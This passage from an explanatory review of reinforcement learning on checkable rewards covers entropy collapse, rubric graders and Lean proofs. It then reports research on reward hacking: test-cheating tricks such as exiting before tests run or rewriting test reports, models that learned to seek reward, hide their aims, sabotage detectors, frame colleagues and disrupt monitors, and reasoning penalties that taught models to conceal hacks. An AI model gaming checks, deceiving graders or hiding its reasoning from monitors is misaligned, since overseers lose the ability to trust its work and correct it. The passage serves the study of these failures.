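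Ding also tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The theory could rank runs by their risk of collapse, but its predictions of which runs would collapse were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time. A bonus for keeping the overall mix of answers balanced didn't solve the problem, because another shared pattern replaced the first and accuracy still suffered.

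Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how hard training has to push toward variety to keep a model from settling on one answer to a single question. They call this settling collapse, and it is the ordinary sharpening in Ding's account. With ten possible answers and groups of 16, one answer always comes to dominate when the pull toward equal probabilities has a weight below 0.363, and the answers always stay spread out when the weight is above 0.766. Between the two, the outcome depends on where the model starts. Sampling more randomly changes how fast the model settles, but not whether it does.

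A bonus for rare answers can also work, but the weight it needs depends on when the software adds it. If the software adds the bonus to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the weight must exceed 1/log(G − 1) for groups of G answers, or about 0.37 for groups of 16. If it adds the bonus after the division, the weight must be two to three times as large.

In tests on MATH-500 with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, placing the bonus before the division prevented collapse and raised pass@32, but pass@1 was lower than without the bonus. This is expected because a bonus that treats all answers alike can't turn a wrong majority into a right one. It only keeps the right answer among the samples, where a later check might find it.

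### Rubrics and the models that apply them

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular request. For a question about a child's fever, one criterion might be that the answer says when to see a doctor. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The checklists in *Soft-SVeRL* are a simple example.

A grader can be more accurate when it judges one instruction at a time. When GPT-OSS-20B judged whole answers, it recognized only 48% of the answers that followed every instruction. When it judged instructions separately, it recognized 87% of the instructions that had been followed. The quality of the checklist also matters. With the same grader, Command R7B reached 82.4% using the DeepSeek model's checklists and 75.1% using checklists written by its own starting version.

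Partial credit can also reward the wrong kind of progress, as *Beyond Binary* shows with code. If a problem has 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones, a program that passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones gets 82% of the credit, while one that passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones gets 50%. In the experiments, models rewarded for the raw share of tests passed did worse on hard contest problems than models rewarded only for passing every test. A rubric full of generic criteria such as "uses clear language" could have the same effect.

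The grader is the more obvious weak point. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria that the grader newly counted as met were ones that three leading models all rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

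The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the other, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied a point, or addressed the right topic without making the required claim.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted weaknesses in the reward by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained certain words, a blessing or self-praise, or used a particular format. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the set words around step 116 but self-praise only around step 478. The model began exploiting a feature sooner if its good answers already tended to contain that feature, probably because training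 was already making those answers more common.

A model judge can also miss the damage done by training on self-praise. The trained model fell from 31.7% to 23.7% on a rule-checked instruction test, but on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, it rose slightly from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gives higher scores for some of the same tricks.

### How long a rubric stays useful

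Rubric rewards often work for a while and then stop working. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger and much more expensive model, score Qwen's answers. On medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240. Sonnet's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

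One judge's score fell while the other's rose. A constant difference in strictness could explain a gap between the two scores, but not their movement in opposite directions, so the model was very probably learning to score well with its particular grader.

Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick works every time. All answers to the same question are scored on the same criteria, which keeps GRPO's comparisons fair. This slowed the decline on science questions but didn't stop it, and the runs ended at about 53%. Stopping near the peak would have given a better result, but a developer needs a trustworthy second judge to know when the peak has been reached.

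Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't need a reliable checker. The model answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the software measures how much less likely those answers become without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four of their main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's scores. With the weak grader, both peaked partway through training, but the grader's own score gave no indication that training should stop.

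### What the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect grader would reward only what the rubric lists. Mahmoud's team trained a model on medical questions with the stronger grader, then asked the panel to compare it with the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults, so the model could increase its reward by writing more. A rubric can list the facts an answer should mention but not every way the answer could mislead.

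This evidence is limited because the three judges are language models and the team ran each setup only once. But the judges agreed on the direction of the changes, and the trained model's answers did contain more incorrect claims.

Writing better rubrics is an obvious response. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training begins, and can be combined with methods such as dropout. Repairs only help with faults that a person or model has looked for.

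### Turning the task into something checkable

In mathematics, RLVR can work as usual if the model writes its proofs in Lean, because the proof checker can supply the reward without anyone estimating the proof's quality. Most of a Lean proof doesn't need to be read, even when it is too long to referee by hand. Readers still need to check the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it, because Lean only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement.

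Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translator writes "two positive whole numbers" instead of "two primes", the resulting statement has a very short proof, and the checker correctly accepts it. Other errors are harder to see. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0, so the claim that a − b is never negative is provable there, although it is false in ordinary arithmetic.

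If the model both translates the theorem into Lean and proves it, and earns the reward whenever Lean accepts the result, training favors translations that are easy to prove. Developers can avoid this by fixing the statement in advance and rejecting proofs that add assumptions or use Lean's placeholder for a missing step. Somebody still has to judge whether the statement matches what the mathematicians meant, because no proof checker can. For many theorems this means reading a page instead of a whole proof, though it takes longer if the statement depends on many new definitions.

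Even a correct formal proof may be unreadable or prove something of no interest, and most advice and essays can't be formalized at all. A developer can check parts of them, such as the arithmetic in a budget or whether a quotation appears in its source. But a reward based only on those parts has the same weakness as the rubrics, because the model can do well on them and still give bad advice.

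## Does learning to cheat a checker change how a model behaves elsewhere?

A model that has learned to cheat a checker may use the same trick on similar tasks. It may also start to seek reward for its own sake, doing whatever it expects a grader to reward even when its users want something else. Or it may behave worse in situations where no checker is involved, for instance by framing a colleague. The evidence that models reuse tricks is good. Researchers have measured a growing tendency to seek reward in one OpenAI model, but an attempt to find it in an open model failed. An experiment at Anthropic found striking examples of the wider misbehavior, but others who repeated it got inconsistent results.

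### The same trick on similar tasks

Training is meant to teach methods that carry over from one problem to the next, and a hack can carry over just as a legitimate method does. The list of train names that Helff and colleagues found is one example.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute fine-tuned open models on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described ways to cheat programming tests. The models learned the tricks but mostly became no more likely to cheat unless the prompt mildly encouraged it. After reinforcement learning on tasks where the tricks earned reward, the OLMo models cheated reliably, but two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI still did not. In separate runs where the prompt described the tricks, one OLMo model learned to cheat and later stopped.

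Models also cheat after training, on tests that outsiders give them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent organization that tests AI models. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and METR detected more cheating by it than by any other public model it had run with the same software. Outsiders can't see the training tasks, so they can't tell which tricks carried over from which tasks.

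### Aiming at the reward itself

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that collects reward by listing train names, without any notion of a grader, would not qualify. OpenAI counts training checkers, evaluations, and monitors that watch the model in use as graders.

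This is hard to measure because a model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards what they want. Reading a model's reasoning helps only partly. On tests built to distinguish these kinds of model, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of Python code, such as list comprehensions, and users prefer the alternative, for-loops. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. Each copy got about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about the users. The documents described what each side liked but never showed a model acting on it, so that the model couldn't simply imitate the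 behavior. The measure is

gap = logit(rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them) − logit(rate when the users want them)

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)). A positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

Giving the two authorities opposing preferences matters because a model may otherwise follow one to please the other. In earlier trials, the researchers taught models about only one authority at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favored comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and switched to comprehensions. When the preferences were opposed, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please on short Python tasks.

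They then applied it to versions of o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew during the run, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the conflict in the documents was between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and EU law, the gap changed comparatively little or not at all. Training seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to any instruction it had read about.

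Code style is harmless, so they repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. The model had made a promise to a supervisor and had to break it to complete its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. On the logit scale, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

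The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it had read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards task completion did not make it more dishonest. The large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. That is still worrying, because it suggests that the model's good behavior depended on what it thought would earn reward.

The o3 run doesn't isolate the effect of cheating, because the model was learning many other things at the same time. A separate experiment comes closer by comparing the unmodified GPT-OSS-120B with a version that others had trained specifically to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader was 33 percentage points in the unmodified model and 86 in the version trained to cheat. The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding. They also can't rule out that some difference between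 the documents favored one side, and in some environments the models often failed to recall the planted beliefs.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on OLMo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR. The effect did not replicate. This was a project for a course, much smaller than the original, but vigji released the code, the documents and every test output, whereas the intermediate versions of o3 are not public.

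Both results could be right. The effect was weak in the early version of o3, and OLMo 3 probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3 did by the end of its run. Also, most of the OLMo models that Helff and colleagues tested never cheated. The planted beliefs may also have affected OLMo's behavior less. RLVR doesn't make every model seek reward to a measurable degree, and the evidence that it can do so in ordinary training comes mainly from one run at one company.

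### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to quantify training pressures that people have mostly argued about in words.

A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. In a simple form it is

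change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + average of w · Δz

Here z is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and w is the factor by which an update multiplies that answer's probability, scaled to average 1. The first term measures selection, which makes a trait more common if it tends to occur in answers that training favors. The second term measures how the trait score of the same answer changes, since training also alters the network that produces the score.

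Suppose 10% of a model's attempts discuss the grader, and these pass 80% of the time while the rest pass 50% of the time. The overall pass rate is 53%. If one update multiplies each attempt's probability by w = 1 + 0.2 × (reward − 0.53), the share that discuss the grader rises from 10% to 10.54%. The calculation is the same whether thinking about the grader caused the extra passes or merely went along with them, which is why the effect is called "hitchhiking".

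The researchers tested the equation by training a model on GSM8K with GRPO for 20 steps and tracking three patterns of activity inside the network. At the start, one pattern was correlated with right answers, one with wrong answers, and one with neither. They froze the way the patterns were scored, which removes the second term. A pattern's initial correlation with reward indicated the direction in which it would change, but not how far or by what path. Commercial training runs go far beyond 20 steps on school math, which gives these correlations much more time to change.

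Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if a run makes 1,000 updates in a single environment, all of them can reinforce both a trick that works only there and a general habit of working out what the grader checks. If the same updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, only 10 can reinforce the trick, but all 1,000 can still reinforce the habit. The prediction fits Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, where the shared wrong answer did best.

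*Physics of RL*, an earlier piece with a toy model, reached the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough. The diversity needed, plotted against the starting frequency, is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting frequency multiplies the diversity needed by about the same factor.

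This is awkward for developers, because they usually add more kinds of task to stop a model from relying on a narrow trick. But variety also favors honest problem-solving, which works across environments too. Reward-seeking has an advantage over honest work only where graders reward something that honest work doesn't supply. Neither the o3 study nor the OLMo replication tests the prediction, because neither changed the variety of tasks while holding computation constant.

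### Worse behavior in unrelated settings

The best-known evidence that learning to cheat makes a model behave worse elsewhere is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. "Emergent misalignment" means that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior also produces other kinds it wasn't trained on.

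The researchers started with a pretrained model and told it about three ways to cheat programming tests, either in the prompt or through invented documents. The first used an object that counts as equal to anything, the second ended the program with a success code before the tests ran, and the third altered the test report so that failures appeared as passes. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to these hacks.

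As the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores rose on tests unrelated to the training tasks. When asked simple questions, such as what its goals were, it reasoned in 50% of responses about hiding its real aims behind an acceptable answer. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

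Inoculation prompting, which here meant adding a line to the training prompt saying that the hacks were acceptable, reduced the final misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. The proposed explanation is that cheating appears alongside other dishonest conduct in the text a model learned from, so an update that makes a forbidden hack more likely also makes other dishonest behavior more likely. If the prompt permits the hack, a cooperative assistant would write the same code, so the update reinforces less dishonesty.

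The explanation fits the result well, since the code and the reward were the same and only the meaning of the act had changed. But inoculation doesn't stop the cheating, so the model doesn't learn the task it was cheating on. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation as a partial remedy and cite later work in which bad behavior still spread.

### A patchier result in open models

Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models because Anthropic hadn't released its model or its environments. They used the same three hacks on hard programming contest problems and trained with DAPO. They modified Anthropic's six tests to remove false alarms such as gibberish and misread questions. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses from models that had learned to cheat, on two of the tests and on average over all six. The runs that used prompts are among the most misaligned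 of these.

| Model | How it learned about the hacks | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 65 | 4 | 12.8 |
| OLMo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 39 | 10 | 10.0 |
| OLMo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 25 | 9 | 6.3 |
| OLMo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 15 | 15 | 5.7 |
| OLMo 32B | Prompt | 27 | 7 | 6.4 |
| OLMo 7B | Prompt | 18 | 1 | 4.0 |
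| GPT-OSS-20B | Prompt | 18 on monitors, 4 on colleagues | see left | 4.1 |

In most of these runs, one test accounts for most of the average. The first OLMo 7B run scored 65% for framing a colleague, 4% for disrupting a monitor, and 2.5% and 5.5% on two sets of questions. These four scores account for the entire 12.8% average across the six tests, so the other two scores must have been close to zero.

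Comparisons with models trained the same way but with the hacks disabled also gave mixed results. With documents, cheating clearly raised the average misalignment score for OLMo 32B. The increase for the first OLMo 7B run is less certain, because the comparison model also became more misaligned. With prompts, the score hardly rose for GPT-OSS-120B. When the team accidentally combined documents and prompts, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat and its misalignment score fell significantly.

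A model can learn to cheat on tests without behaving worse in general. The GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's own post-training, which may have protected them. The stricter grading explains some of the difference from Anthropic's figures, but not why the results differ so much between models graded the same way.

### What a seeded experiment can show

Both teams made cheating far more likely by telling the models about the hacks and choosing environments where the hacks worked. Golechha and colleagues also picked problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, and for the models trained on documents they adjusted the settings to encourage exploration. The experiments therefore examine what happens once a model has learned to cheat, but they don't measure how often ordinary training produces cheating.

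Even that answer depends on how the researchers taught the model about the hacks. Training on the invented documents raised the misalignment scores of OLMo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any reinforcement learning, although Anthropic had seen no such effect in its model. In the British runs that used prompts, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them, so training rewarded disobedience as well as cheating. This is the reverse of inoculation and might be expected to make misalignment spread more.

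The hacks were also blatant. Ending a program before its tests run is plainly not a solution, whereas mishandling an empty list may be an honest mistake. If the damage comes from rewarding acts that the model associates with dishonesty, ordinary weak tests, which miss bugs like this one, should do less damage.

However, a model doesn't need a researcher to tell it about these tricks. Documents about reward hacking may already be in ordinary pretraining data, as Golechha and colleagues point out. Anthropic's environments also came from its real training. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic writes that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage such behavior. The company evidently thinks ordinary training can contribute to the problem. But we can't tell from an incident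 how much of the behavior came from cheating in training, because there is no comparison run.

### Why developers avoid scoring the chain of thought

Penalizing a model for writing in its reasoning that it is going to cheat may not stop the cheating. The model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning it, and the checker still rewards cheating.

Suppose a passing program gets a reward of 1, and the software subtracts 0.5 if the reasoning discusses a shortcut. An honest attempt fails and gets 0, an openly discussed hack gets 0.5, and an unmentioned hack gets 1. GRPO gives these three rollouts advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Because of the penalty, training reinforces the unmentioned hack over the openly discussed one, and the honest attempt still has the lowest advantage.

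In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

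If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. The number discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop in wording must then have come from less discussion of shortcuts in general, rather than from hacks that were no longer mentioned in the reasoning.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the change in the other run, although this is only one pair of small runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

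Developers sometimes reward the form of the reasoning, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. This is less likely to teach a model to hide its shortcuts than penalizing reasoning that mentions misconduct, because leaving out the shortcuts does not particularly help the model keep to one language.

Reasoning can be inaccurate even when it isn't scored. Golechha and colleagues found that GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model could have an effect similar to scoring the reasoning. With the penalty weight β at 0.02, OLMo 32B more often cheated while its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. With β at 0, it tended to discuss the hack openly. One possible reason is that the penalty covers the reasoning as well as the code, and the reference model rarely wrote about cheating. The runs with open reasoning also showed more misalignment on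 the other tests, so less discussion of cheating doesn't necessarily mean that a model's behavior has changed more.
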